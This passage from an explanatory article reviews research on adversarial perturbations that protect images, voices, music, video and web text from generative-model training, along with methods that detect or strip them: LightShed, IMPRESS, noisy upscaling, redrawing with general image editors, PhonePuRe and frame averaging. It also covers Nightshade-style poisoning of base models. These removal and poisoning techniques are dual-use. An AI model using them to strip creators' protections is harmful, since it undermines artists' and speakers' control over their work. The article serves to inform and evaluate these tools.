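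The researchers also used a Fourier transform to compare the perturbations with the pictures. The transform of a computer-generated picture of a hand showed a star whose arms matched the main directions of the shading. Glaze added energy along these arms, whereas random noise would have added it in all directions. Nightshade also followed the directions already present in the pictures, though in one example it added more energy at both the lowest and highest frequencies.

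The paper describes the perturbations as having low entropy, meaning that they are partly predictable from the picture, so a network can learn to predict them. This is consistent with LightShed's detection rule, which flags high entropy in the autoencoder's output. That output is nearly blank for a clean picture, and a perturbation can be regular enough for the autoencoder to learn while still making the output far more varied than a blank one.

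Some of the paper's evidence is weaker. In one test, the researchers blacked out one small area of the clean picture at a time and measured how much the result differed from the protected picture. They took a large difference to mean that the perturbation depended on that area. But blacking out a bright area causes a large difference whatever the perturbation is, and the researchers acknowledge that lighting dominated the results on smooth objects. The Fourier comparison doesn't have this problem, though it also covers only a few dozen pictures.

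### Faint perturbations and random noise

The same researchers made 288 more test images by laying patterns over one clean picture, using every combination of six patterns, six masks and eight strengths. Three of the patterns came from the protection tools, and three were random noise. The masks let more of the pattern through in some places than in others.

| Pattern laid over the picture | Share LightShed flagged |
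|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Fine random noise | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0% |

The figures for Glaze and Nightshade probably measure something narrower than detection rates for the tools themselves, which is how the paper treats them. Six masks and eight strengths give 48 images for each pattern, and every percentage in the table is consistent with that total. Glaze's 50% would be 24 of 48. The masks also weakened the patterns, so the 50% is better evidence about weakened Glaze perturbations than about images an artist has protected in the normal way.

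Across all six patterns, LightShed flagged 30.6% of the images perturbed at the lowest strength and 72.2% of those perturbed at medium strengths. Images may therefore be harder to detect if the artist chose a weak setting to avoid spoiling a flat background, but a weaker perturbation also protects less. Images perturbed with both tools were the easiest to detect.

The result for fine random noise is more worrying for a trainer. If LightShed flags ordinary noise three times out of four, it might also flag grainy photographs, and its perfect score on clean pictures would depend on how few grainy ones the test included. But in the paper's text, the Glaze pattern has some of the highest entropy, about 2.4, while the table gives that value for fine random noise and only 0.9 for Glaze. A trainer should therefore test the detector on grainy photographs before relying on either.

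LightShed missed the enlarged noise because its autoencoder had never learned to reproduce such coarse blotches. Its output stayed almost blank. A new protection tool with an unfamiliar pattern could escape detection in the same way, at least until a trainer downloaded the tool and made new training pairs.

Owners can't switch to random noise to avoid detection, because encoders damp it. Pushing the features in a chosen direction requires some regularity, which a detector can learn. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models* (2026), Martin, Chan and Ma tested how much irregularity would help. They generated random patterns that differed from picture to picture, with fine noise in textured areas such as leaves and coarser noise in flat ones such as sky. LightShed still detected them, at a rate between those for Glaze and Nightshade. The patterns were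 only a probe and had no protective effect, so a working tool with the same irregularity would be harder to build. Martin and colleagues also caution that detectors that don't reconstruct the perturbation may respond to different features.

### Dropping or cleaning a flagged picture

Once a detector flags a picture, the trainer can drop it from the dataset or try to clean it. Nightshade's developers point out that dropping it achieves the owner's goal of keeping the picture out of the training data. On this view, a good detector makes Nightshade more useful. The perturbation acts as a request not to train on the picture, and the trainer has a selfish reason to respect it.

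Dropping poisoned images is also the sensible choice for most trainers of base models. If one picture in 10,000 is poisoned, a trainer who drops them all loses only 0.01% of the data. Cleaning them instead poisons the model if the subtraction fails. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* later retested LightShed and found that it did not effectively remove Mist.

Someone who wants to imitate one artist, however, may have only 20 pictures. If all of them carry Glaze, dropping them leaves nothing to train on, so the imitator has to clean them. A failed attempt also does the imitator less harm, because fine-tuning takes minutes and they can look at the results and try again. LightShed's ability to detect perturbations therefore matters mainly to companies that train base models, while its ability to remove them is the greater threat to an individual artist's style. Foerster said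 in a University of Cambridge statement that artists need to know "they are still at risk".

Some owners want more than to have their own pictures dropped. They use Nightshade to make all unlicensed scraping riskier, in the hope that companies will pay for pictures instead. An accurate detector that is cheap to run undermines that plan, because a company can discard the protected pictures and go on scraping the rest. Only the artists who used Nightshade then benefit, because their work stays out of the model.

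This would change if protection became common in a particular field. Suppose 40% of new fantasy illustrations carried a perturbation. A company that dropped them all would have a noticeably poorer dataset for that kind of picture, and it would have to choose between removing the perturbations, buying licences and doing without the images. It would be more tempted to remove the perturbations if removal worked well.

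## Testing whether protections survive removal

Someone who copies a protected picture can keep it until a better way to remove the protection appears, and the artist can't update that copy. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this argument about photographs of faces in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, before Glaze existed. Much of the later testing of protective tools follows from their argument.

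"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes protection as a game played in rounds. In each round, people publish perturbed photographs and a trainer collects them. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the trainer keeps all the old photographs. If a model from round ten resists the perturbations from rounds one to nine, the trainer can train it on those photographs and ignore the newer ones. A better tool in round ten doesn't help people whose old photographs are already in the collection, because a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A perturbation therefore has to work against every model built while the old pictures remain useful.

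Two tools failed this test within a year of release. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against a face-recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool released in January 2021, failed against a system built for the test from CLIP, a model also released that month. In both cases, the trainer knew nothing about the tool and had only switched to a newer model.

A trainer who knows which tool people use doesn't have to wait. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran both tools on photographs of other people, then trained a model to extract similar features from clean and perturbed photographs of the same person. The model then recognised people whose photographs it had not trained on, even though those photographs were also perturbed. In principle, a tool could prevent this by adding secret randomness for each user, so that one person's perturbations reveal little about another's.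 The researchers called designing such a tool an open problem and noted that it would still fail against a trainer who waits.

The argument also applies to art, except that a style can change faster than a face, so an artist's old pictures may become less useful to an imitator. But an imitator needs only about 20 pictures and can choose the ones with the weakest protection.

### IMPRESS and the objections to it

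*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first published removal method designed for tools like Glaze. The method exploits a side effect of the perturbation. A clean picture looks almost the same after passing through an image generator's encoder and decoder, but a picture protected with Glaze comes back visibly changed because it has the features of another style. In one example, a protected Monet came back looking more like a Cubist painting.

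IMPRESS searches for a picture that passes through the encoder and decoder unchanged but still looks like the protected one:

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − D(Φ(x′))‖² + α × max( LPIPS(x′, x_p) − p, 0 )

Here x_p is the protected picture, x′ the cleaned one, Φ the encoder and D the decoder. The first term is zero if the decoder reproduces x′ exactly. The second is zero if x′ stays within a perceptual distance p of x_p. The protected picture looks nearly the same as the original, so the search doesn't need the original.

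The owner could respond by adding the first term to the search for the perturbation, so that the protected picture also comes back unchanged. Cao and colleagues tried this and found it hard to produce an effective perturbation. The two aims conflict because Glaze gives a picture the features of another style, and the decoder turns those features into a picture in that style.

Glaze's developers disputed the claim that IMPRESS, a method by Cao and colleagues, defeats their tool. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of their objections: Cao and colleagues used automatic measures instead of human raters, and their method worked poorly for contemporary artists. The second objection matters because a base model can already imitate Monet before fine-tuning, so a convincing imitation doesn't prove that the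 perturbation is gone. Imitating a living illustrator whose work is rare in the base model's training data is a fairer test.

### A test with human raters

Hönig and colleagues designed their own study to meet both objections. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones who were unlikely to feature much in the base model's training data. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth at the strongest settings, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures. Each fine-tuned model generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a shoe".

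Raters saw each picture next to one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. Five people chose the picture they thought was higher quality, and five chose the one they thought was closer to the artist's style. If raters choose the imitation made from protected work 50% of the time, the protection has had no visible effect, while a result near 0% means it worked almost perfectly.

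The researchers tested four ways of removing the protection. The simplest added a little random noise. DiffPure used a diffusion model to purify the pictures, and another method was a modified version of IMPRESS. The last, which they call noisy upscaling, adds noise and then redraws the picture with a model made for enlarging images. The table gives the percentage of votes for the imitation made from protected work, averaged over the two questions.

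| Treatment of the protected pictures | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze 1.1.1 | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 26.5 | 14.2 |
| Random noise | 25.9 | 32.5 | 28.2 |
| Modified IMPRESS | 30.4 | 31.6 | 34.5 |
| DiffPure | 28.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5 | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Best of the four for each prompt | 54.5 | 53.9 | 57.7 |

Noisy upscaling worked best, with a median above 40% for each tool. It did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), which counters the developers' objection about famous painters. Each figure in the table is based on about 1,000 votes, so the gap between 40.5% and 50% is probably real. Glaze still made the imitations slightly worse on average, but by much less than artists would want.

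Hönig and colleagues also conclude that an imitator who tries all four methods and keeps the best picture matches or beats imitation from unprotected work. The bottom row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the votes that picked the best method apparently also counted towards its score, inflating it. If all four methods were as good as training on unprotected pictures, and the ten raters for each prompt chose at random, this procedure would give a score of about 66%. Scores of 54% to 58% are therefore compatible with some remaining protection.

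The first row also counts against Glaze, because nobody tried to remove the protection in that test. When asked only about style, raters preferred the imitation from Glaze-protected work to the one from unprotected work 30.8% of the time. In the original evaluation of Glaze, about 6% of imitations from protected work succeeded and about 4% of those from unprotected work failed. Hönig and colleagues calculate from these figures that the protected version should have been preferred at most 10% of the time.

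Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in fine-tuning scripts. Hönig and colleagues used a standard public script, while Glaze's developers used their own, which they shared. Hönig and colleagues report that the developers' script ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper says version 2.1, and that it made worse imitations even from unprotected pictures. Artists can't control which script an imitator uses, so protection that depends on the script is unreliable even against someone who has never heard of Glaze.

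The two studies also used different raters. Most raters in the Glaze survey were professional artists. Hönig and colleagues recruited paid online workers because most artists they approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. These workers may miss differences in brushwork that a painter would see, but Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers include the people who buy art, so an imitation that convinces them can cost an artist money.

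Results varied greatly between artists. When the researchers used noisy upscaling against Glaze, the contemporary artist A1 had the strongest protection. Raters preferred the imitation from protected work in 12% of votes on quality and 30% on style. For another contemporary artist, A4, the figures were 54% and 58%. Each figure comes from 50 votes, so chance could move it by about 14 points either way, but not by enough to explain the difference between the two artists. A1's style was also hard to imitate from unprotected work, so the perturbation may account for only part of A1's result. Artists have no simple way to find out whether their own protection would hold up as A1's did or fail as A4's did.

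### Glaze 2.1 and the developers' reply

Glaze 2.0 and a new version of Mist came out after the survey had ended. Hönig and colleagues tried noisy upscaling on both, using cartoon-style work by one artist, Stas Voloshin. Both new versions left more visible marks than the old ones, but the researchers still judged the imitations nearly perfect. They ran no survey this time, and cartoons with flat colours are among the hardest pictures for Glaze to protect.

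The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The project compares the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a diffusion model fill the holes with predicted detail. Removing more of the perturbation therefore also removes more of the artist's own detail. The project says this often spoils faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures, and that an imitator who trains a model on the results gets a degraded version of the style.

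This objection became weaker when Hönig and colleagues shared their code. The project had first tested its own version of the method, and it acknowledged that the original code produced better pictures. The survey results also weaken the objection, because raters compared the quality of the final imitations and still chose the one made from protected work more than 39% of the time.

Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which they described as a short-term adjustment to make the perturbation more resistant to noisy upscaling, with a stronger update to follow. Hönig and colleagues accept that version 2.1 protects against the particular methods they tested. It is hard to tell how large the improvement is, because the evidence the project published with it consists of sample pictures, without a survey or success rates. The main removal studies of 2026 tested Mist and other tools, not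 Glaze 2.1. The Glaze home page mentions no further change to the protection in version 2.2.

The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze Project compares its tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though people keep finding ways around them. It argues that artists are losing work to imitators now, and that they will update their tools and protect their pictures again as needed.

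The comparison with virus scanners fails for pictures that have already been downloaded, which is where the timing argument is strongest. An updated scanner protects every file on the computer, including old ones, but Glaze 2.1 doesn't protect a picture that someone downloaded with version 1.1 on it. Replacing the picture on the artist's website doesn't remove the old copy from an archive. The project's argument about immediate harm is stronger, because a perturbation that stops casual imitators for two years may save an artist some commissions even if it fails in the third year.

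### General image editors as removal tools

Hönig and colleagues combined several programs to remove a perturbation. By 2026, an imitator could get a similar result by asking an ordinary image editor to clean up the picture. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* tested five general-purpose models, including the open model FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave each model a short plain-language request that they did not adapt to any particular protection.

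They tested six schemes, but three are watermarks, which identify a picture's origin and don't stop a model from learning from it. A fourth, SIREN, marks pictures so that an owner can later tell whether a model trained on them. FLUX reduced the share of generated pictures that the owner could trace from 100% to 1.6%. A fifth, UnGANable, protects photographs of faces from manipulation by an older kind of generator. An open model restored the person's identity in 77.8% of cases, though simple smoothing restored it in 63%.

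Mist was the only style protection among the six. The researchers took 19 Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh, cleaned them with FLUX, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. They used a CLIP model to classify the style of the imitations. Van Gogh's style was among the model's top three predictions for 74.6% of them, compared with 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised removal method, and 1.3% with no cleaning. His style was the top prediction far less often, at 4.1% with FLUX, 0.7% with INSIGHT and 0% with no cleaning.

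The general editor clearly did better than the specialised method in this test, but 74.6% overstates how good the imitations were, because any of three guesses could count as correct. The test also has both weaknesses that Glaze's developers saw in IMPRESS, since it relies on an automatic measure and uses a painter whose style the base model already knows.

The same paper reports a survey comparing methods for removing Mist, including noisy upscaling and LightShed, which learns to subtract a tool's perturbation. The survey used photographs of cats instead of artworks, and Textual Inversion as the imitation method. Fifteen people compared pictures made after each removal method with pictures made from unprotected photographs. They preferred the unprotected version to LightShed's more than 85% of the time, and the researchers concluded that LightShed fails to remove Mist.

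However, the raters saw no significant difference between the unprotected version and the one made from uncleaned Mist-protected photographs. With only about 20 pairs for each treatment, the survey may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. But if Mist did little damage in this test, LightShed's poor result may have come from damage that LightShed itself did to the pictures. The test is therefore only weak evidence that Mist resisted removal, though it is good evidence that LightShed's output was of low quality.

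GPT-4o did best. Raters considered its pictures more faithful to the subject than those from unprotected photographs in over 80% of comparisons. In a second survey, six participants judged its pictures more faithful than those from LightShed and noisy upscaling in at least 87% of pairs. This may be partly because GPT-4o redraws a photograph more freely and makes it look better than the original. With an artist's work, this kind of improvement could erase the quirks that an imitator wants to copy. Neither survey tested this, because the subject was a cat rather than an artist's style.

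### Editing a protected picture

Other studies looked at editing, which doesn't involve training a model on the picture. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections, including PhotoGuard and Mist, on 2,100 editing tasks in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. Their main removal method redraws the protected picture using a model with a different design from the one the owner used to compute the perturbation. They trained the redrawing model on public pictures, none of them protected.

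They measured how closely each edit matched the same edit of the clean picture. Cleaning improved the match by 3 to 6 decibels for all six protections, which means the average squared difference between pixels fell by about 50% to 75%. FID, for which lower is better, fell by 50% to 70%. Both measures are automatic and may miss flaws a person would notice.

Zhao and colleagues also explain why poor transfer hurts an image owner more than it hurts someone attacking a classifier. If a perturbation doesn't affect a second classifier, the attack fails and the picture stays the same. But a single image generator that resists the perturbation can redraw the picture correctly without it. Every other model can then use the copy, including the one the owner designed the perturbation to defeat.

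Protecting an image may make edits to it match the prompt more closely. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, edited protected and unprotected copies of the same pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared how well the results matched the prompt. When they changed the style of photographs protected with PhotoGuard, the edited version of the protected copy matched the prompt at least as well in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the measure. For artworks protected with Glaze or Mist, the figure was 54% to 57%. They suggest that the model replaces the perturbation as if it were noise, guided by the prompt.

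The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the measures compare the edited picture only with the text prompt. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a girl by a cabin and asks for two cats on a couch. An edit that shows the cats and ignores the girl will score well, even though it doesn't misuse her image. A high score therefore shows that the model produced a picture that fits the prompt despite the protection, but that picture may contain nothing that needed protecting.

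### Perturbations designed to survive removal

An owner can also plan for removal by simulating it during the search for a perturbation. After each step, the program cleans the picture as an opponent would, measures how much of the effect is left, and adjusts the perturbation to keep more of it.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* reports a small test of this idea on 17 photographs from which the researchers had already removed UnGANable's protection. They recomputed the perturbations with one of the open editing models in the loop, then used the same model to try to remove them. Only three of the photographs kept their protection, and the search for new perturbations stopped making progress after four steps. In a similar attempt with SIREN, cleaning still reduced the detection rate from 99% to zero.

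The researchers saw more promise in hiding the signal in slow variations across the picture, since editing models mostly replace fine detail. Owners could still detect VINE, a watermark that works this way, in 87.8% of pictures after FLUX redrew them. But the signal was concentrated at the edges of the picture, and trimming less than 1% of the image nearly eliminated it.

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, made a stronger attempt by training a diffusion model to generate the perturbations. The model first learned from examples produced by an ordinary step-by-step search. In a second stage, the program compressed, resized or added noise to some of the protected pictures before scoring them, and rewarded the model for whatever effect remained. Training happens once, and protecting a picture then takes about a second, compared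 with between 4 seconds and 28 minutes for the eight older tools tested.

The generator also uses a new objective. Let r be the denoiser's error on a picture, meaning the noise it predicts minus the noise that the program actually added. Older tools such as AdvDM simply make r larger. Park and colleagues choose a target picture, calculate its average error r_t, and push the error r_p of every protected picture in that direction:

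maximise over δ: (r_p · r_t) / ‖r_t‖

A model that trains on the protected pictures learns to correct for their errors. These corrections largely cancel out if the errors point in different directions, but if the errors all point the same way, the model learns a consistent bias that distorts everything it generates in that style. In a test on faces, the older objective increased the size of the error from 40.5 to 57.4 but gave little protection. The new one increased it only to 52.1, yet the fine-tuned model hardly reproduced the faces.

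The next table shows how well this protection held up when someone processed the pictures before fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. The face score is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by their similarity to the real person. The painting score measures how close the imitations come to the artist's style. Lower scores mean better protection, and each figure covers ten people or ten artists.

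| Processing before fine-tuning | Faces, unprotected | Faces, protected | Paintings, unprotected | Paintings, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.070 | 0.414 | 0.145 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.123 | 0.398 | 0.280 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.221 | 0.398 | 0.281 |
| Reduction to half size | 0.415 | 0.176 | 0.375 | 0.278 |
| Slight blur | 0.400 | 0.165 | 0.387 | 0.260 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.400 |
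| Redrawing with FLUX | 0.389 | 0.373 | 0.362 | 0.368 |

The new generator's protection withstands ordinary processing clearly better than that of older tools. On JPEG-compressed faces, it scored 0.123, compared with 0.338 for the best older tool and 0.408 for PhotoGuard, whose protection practically disappeared. It also held up against WebP compression and blur, which were not part of its training. Much of the improvement comes from the processing step in training, since a version trained without it scored 0.209 on compressed faces.

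Paintings benefited less. Protection lowered the style score by 65% without processing, but by only about 30% after JPEG compression. An artist who posts on a website that compresses every upload would therefore get less than half of the effect measured without compression. The perturbations are also easier to see than Glaze's. Their average LPIPS distance on paintings was 0.164, or 0.123 in a weaker version, compared with Glaze's usual budget of 0.05.

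Noisy upscaling and FLUX removed nearly all of the protection, as they did with the older tools. The unprotected scores for faces vary between 0.389 and 0.437 from row to row, so the small difference in the FLUX row means little. Park and colleagues suggest adding these stronger removal methods to the training, which would require more computation during training but not slow down the finished tool. They say it is still unknown whether this would work. The failed attempt with UnGANable suggests it will be difficult, though that test used a different search and only 17 photographs.

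Protections can also fail when an imitator just uses a later base model, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described. Park and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned other models on the protected faces without trying to remove the perturbations. Their protection worked almost as well on version 2.1 as on version 1.5. On SDXL, which has a retrained encoder, the face score was 0.461 with their protection and 0.662 without. All five older tools they tried on SDXL scored above 0.68, so they gave no protection.

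In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed perturbations to mislead a classifier even after one purifier had processed the image. At a budget of only 4/255, the same perturbations misled the classifier an average of 80.4% of the time after other purifiers had processed the image. Different purifiers evidently share weaknesses, so an owner might not need to anticipate each one. But Wang and colleagues didn't test image generators, and making a classifier choose any wrong label is much easier than spoiling a generator's imitation of a style after purification and fine-tuning.

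### Fine-tuning results and base-model poisoning

These removal tests all concern imitation by fine-tuning, editing, or tracing and watermarking. None measured whether a base model still learns a false meaning from cleaned Nightshade pictures. The removal methods may well work on them, since Nightshade also relies on a small change that misleads the encoder. But the success rates don't carry over, because an imitator needs 20 usable pictures, while a company has to worry about thousands of poisoned ones among hundreds of millions.

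Cost is one difference. If redrawing a picture took one second, redrawing 600 million would take one graphics card 19 years, or a thousand cards about a week. A large company could afford that, but redrawing would also replace fine detail in every unperturbed picture with a model's guesses. Redrawing only the pictures a detector flags would be much cheaper, and dropping them would be cheaper still.

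The evidence on newer models is also mixed. In Nightshade's tests, poison computed on one model worked at least 72% of the time on another, including SDXL. Park and colleagues found that older protections against fine-tuning stopped working on SDXL. The perturbations had different aims, and the Nightshade tests used a different kind of training, so neither result predicts how today's Nightshade images would affect a base model released in 2027.

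The timing argument applies differently to poisoning. Glaze has to protect a style for as long as people want to imitate it, so a removal method discovered in five years still hurts the artist. Nightshade can damage a model as soon as a company trains on the pictures, and discovering a removal method later doesn't recover the computing time already spent. But a company that keeps the pictures can clean them and train again, and one that waits for a reliable removal method before using them avoids the damage altogether.

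## Protecting sound, video and written web pages

An owner can perturb a sound recording much as they would a picture. A video is a series of pictures, but it gives an opponent many nearly identical versions of each picture. Text contains no numbers that an owner could change slightly, so tools for writers leave the visible page unchanged and alter what programs read in the underlying file.

### Voice cloning

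Recent voice-cloning programs need only a few seconds of a person's speech. An encoder turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The program uses the embedding to read any text in that voice or to make someone else's speech sound like it. The person cloning the voice doesn't have to train a model, so a protective perturbation has to work at inference, by changing the embedding enough that the copy sounds like another person.

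Owners can hide such a perturbation because a loud sound masks quieter ones at similar frequencies, including those just before or after it. A psychoacoustic model estimates how loud an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before people notice it. The protection program can then put more of the perturbation under a loud vowel than in a pause. VoiceGuard, a 2023 tool, uses such a model. MP3 compression relies on the same effect to discard detail that listeners wouldn't hear, so it may also discard part of the perturbation.

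AntiFake, also from 2023, computes its perturbation on several cloning models at once, which makes it more likely to work on others. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested it alongside VoiceGuard and an older tool, AttackVC. They took five sentences from each of 25 speakers and cloned them with six programs. They kept the 739 clones that at least one of two speaker-verification systems accepted as the real person. Then they repeated the cloning with protected recordings, both before and after trying to remove the perturbation.

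The table gives the percentage of clones that the verification systems accepted, so lower figures mean better protection. Each range covers the results from the two systems. SpeakerGuard applies ordinary processing such as filtering and compression, AudioPure purifies the sound with a diffusion model, and PhonePuRe is the researchers' own method.

| Protection | No cleaning | SpeakerGuard | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
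|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16 | 15–19 | 40–45 | 66–76 |
| AttackVC | 11 | 37–39 | 73–78 | 75–86 |
| VoiceGuard | 4 | 16–22 | 66–71 | 72–83 |

AntiFake withstood cleaning best, but its average without cleaning combines very different results for different cloning programs. The systems accepted at most 6% of the clones made with the four programs whose internals AntiFake could use, but 33% to 46% of those made with the other two. Someone who posts a recording can't know which program a cloner will choose, so the higher figures are more realistic.

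Cleaning can also damage the voice. When AntiFake recordings were cleaned with a purifier called DualPure, the systems accepted only 1% to 4% of the resulting clones, fewer than without cleaning. Fan and colleagues point out that earlier purifiers were designed for classifiers, which need only coarse features. Noise strong enough to mask a perturbation also obscures the details that distinguish speakers.

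PhonePuRe therefore adds a second stage that restores some of this detail. It uses a transcript to identify the speech sound at each moment, then looks up what that sound looks like on average in a large collection of speech. A second diffusion model uses these averages as a guide. The researchers ran clean recordings through the first stage and trained this model to turn the results back into the originals. It also works on protected recordings, because clean and protected speech are much alike after the first stage. A cloner can therefore use PhonePuRe without knowing which protection tool the owner chose, whereas LightShed's developers needed copies of the tools.

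Twenty listeners also judged the clones made after PhonePuRe to be closer to the real speaker than those made after other purifiers.

Fan and colleagues then assumed that the owner had full knowledge of the purifier. They recomputed AttackVC's perturbations with the cleaning included in the search, and one verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. This is weak evidence about the best an owner could do, because cleaning had already weakened AttackVC more than any other tool, and the researchers had to approximate the gradients because exact ones needed too much memory. As Carlini and Wagner found with detectors, a first adaptive attempt can fail because it is poorly designed.

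### Music

HarmonyCloak is meant to stop models from learning from instrumental music. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes how it makes the training loss nearly zero, so that the model has almost nothing left to learn from the piece. Mist does the opposite, making the training loss as large as possible.

It is designed for models that predict each element of a piece from the ones before it:

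minimise over θ and δ: −Σ log f_θ( xₜ | xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₚ + δₜ₋ₚ ), with ‖δ‖ smaller than ε

Here xₜ is the element at time t, p is the number of earlier elements the model uses, and f_θ is the probability it gives to the correct next element. Training corrects that element's score in proportion to one minus this probability, so the correction is fifty times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. A model that already predicts the perturbed piece almost perfectly will therefore hardly change, and will learn little about how the composer writes.

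The protection depends on the perturbed piece being as easy for the trainer's model to predict as it was for the owner's model. If the perturbation doesn't lower a model's loss, that model will learn from the music as usual. As with protected photographs, a trainer can keep the files until such a model exists.

### Averaging video frames

Imitators can also fine-tune an image generator on frames from a video. A five-minute video at 60 frames a second has 18,000 frames. *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery* (Passananti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found in tests that 30 good frames were enough to imitate most kinds of video, though animated films took 60.

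Running a tool such as Glaze on every frame of a video leaves the protection vulnerable to averaging, because these tools make random choices and perturb nearly identical frames quite differently. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120 in five consecutive frames, and the tool changes it to 131, 112, 117, 127 and 115. The average is 120.4, almost the original value. Averaging n unrelated perturbations divides their typical size by √n, so averaging five frames leaves about 45% of that size. Averaging would smear anything that moves, so the researchers averaged only pixels that differed between frames by less than a set amount and treated larger differences as movement.

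People then compared original frames with imitations. The protection rate, the share who considered the imitation unsuccessful, was 17.7% for unprotected video. With frame-by-frame protection, the mean rate across Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth was 64.3%, but it fell to 23.8% after averaging.

For Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, averaging reduced the distance between the features of the original and protected frames by only about 30%, but it removed most of the protection. This doesn't fit well with the Glaze developers' argument that even a weakened perturbation spoils an imitation by blending two styles. One possible explanation is that much of the remaining distance came from blur rather than a change of style.

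Passananti and colleagues, who work in the laboratory that developed Glaze, responded with a system called Gimbal:

1. Gimbal divides the video into scenes in which neighbouring frames differ very little.
2. It averages the frames of each scene and repaints the result in another style. This picture is the shared target for the whole scene.
3. It perturbs the first frame towards the target. For each later frame, it checks how well the previous perturbation still works, then reuses it, adjusts it or computes a new one.

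Neighbouring frames then carry nearly the same perturbation, so averaging does not remove it. With Gimbal, the protection rate after averaging was 64.5%. Results depended on the kind of video. When artists rated video-game footage protected with Glaze, the rate was 92% with frame-by-frame protection, 19% when those frames were averaged, and 98% with Gimbal even after averaging. For animated films, which the general public rated, the corresponding rates were 45%, 15% and 37%.

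Gimbal also makes the protection faster and less noticeable. Protecting a five-minute video at 30 frames a second took an estimated 11 hours on a powerful graphics card, instead of 88. Perturbations that change from frame to frame appear as flicker, and the share of viewers who noticed perturbations in anime clips fell from 49% to 18%.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own system by forcing it to split one scene in two, so that similar frames would have different targets, but this barely weakened the protection. Gimbal addresses only the weakness created by having many similar frames. An imitator can still clean single frames with noisy upscaling, as with any other picture. The study also used the researchers' own versions of the three tools, all with the same per-pixel limit of about 18/255, so its figures don't measure the programs that artists download.

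### Fonts that hide the real words

A computer stores each letter as a code, and any change to the code produces a different character. Tools that protect text therefore exploit the difference between the page a browser displays and its underlying HTML file. People read the displayed page, while most large-scale scrapers copy the HTML, as TechSpot notes.

ShieldFont, a free web font released in the summer of 2026, is based on this difference. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. They call it "a practical opt-out from unauthorized AI training" in their white paper, quoted in Ars Technica's *The web’s newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026).

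A font contains drawn shapes, called glyphs, and rules for choosing between them. A common rule replaces an "f" followed by an "i" with a single joined shape. ShieldFont applies this feature, called OpenType glyph substitution, to whole words. Before publication, an encoder replaces a noun in the HTML, such as "river", with another noun, such as "engine". The font has a rule that draws "river" wherever "engine" occurs, so visitors see the original word while scrapers copy the replacement.

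The substitutes are supposed to keep sentences grammatical so that the text passes a trainer's quality filters, but the results can still be odd. In ShieldFont's *Live demo*, the HTML of an essay about giving up public writing includes the words "why I beefed microwaving that". According to dev.ua, ShieldFont replaces 24.5% of the words on a page and 45.8% of the meaningful ones. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* reports that, in the makers' own tests, the swapped words changed the factual claim in 55.8% of passages.

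A scraper can recover the original text by taking a screenshot and running text-recognition software on it, which takes more computation than copying HTML. It can also read the substitution rules in the font and reverse them. Browsers need these rules to display the page, so anyone who can download the page can also download the rules. The makers acknowledge that someone who targets a particular website could do this. Publishers can choose among three sets of substitutions or make a private one, but a program that reads the rules from whatever font a page uses could probably handle those as well.

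A newer tool, Sans AI from RMIT University in Australia, has a simpler mechanism. Foley (2026), in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*, describes it as a font that looks like Courier but turns into nonsense when scraped. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, found that two of its three options, for social media and for websites, don't use a font. They store each word backwards with a hidden instruction to display it from right to left, replace some letters with similar-looking Cyrillic ones, and insert invisible characters. A trainer could undo these changes with one short program because they follow the same pattern on every page.

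### Traps for crawlers

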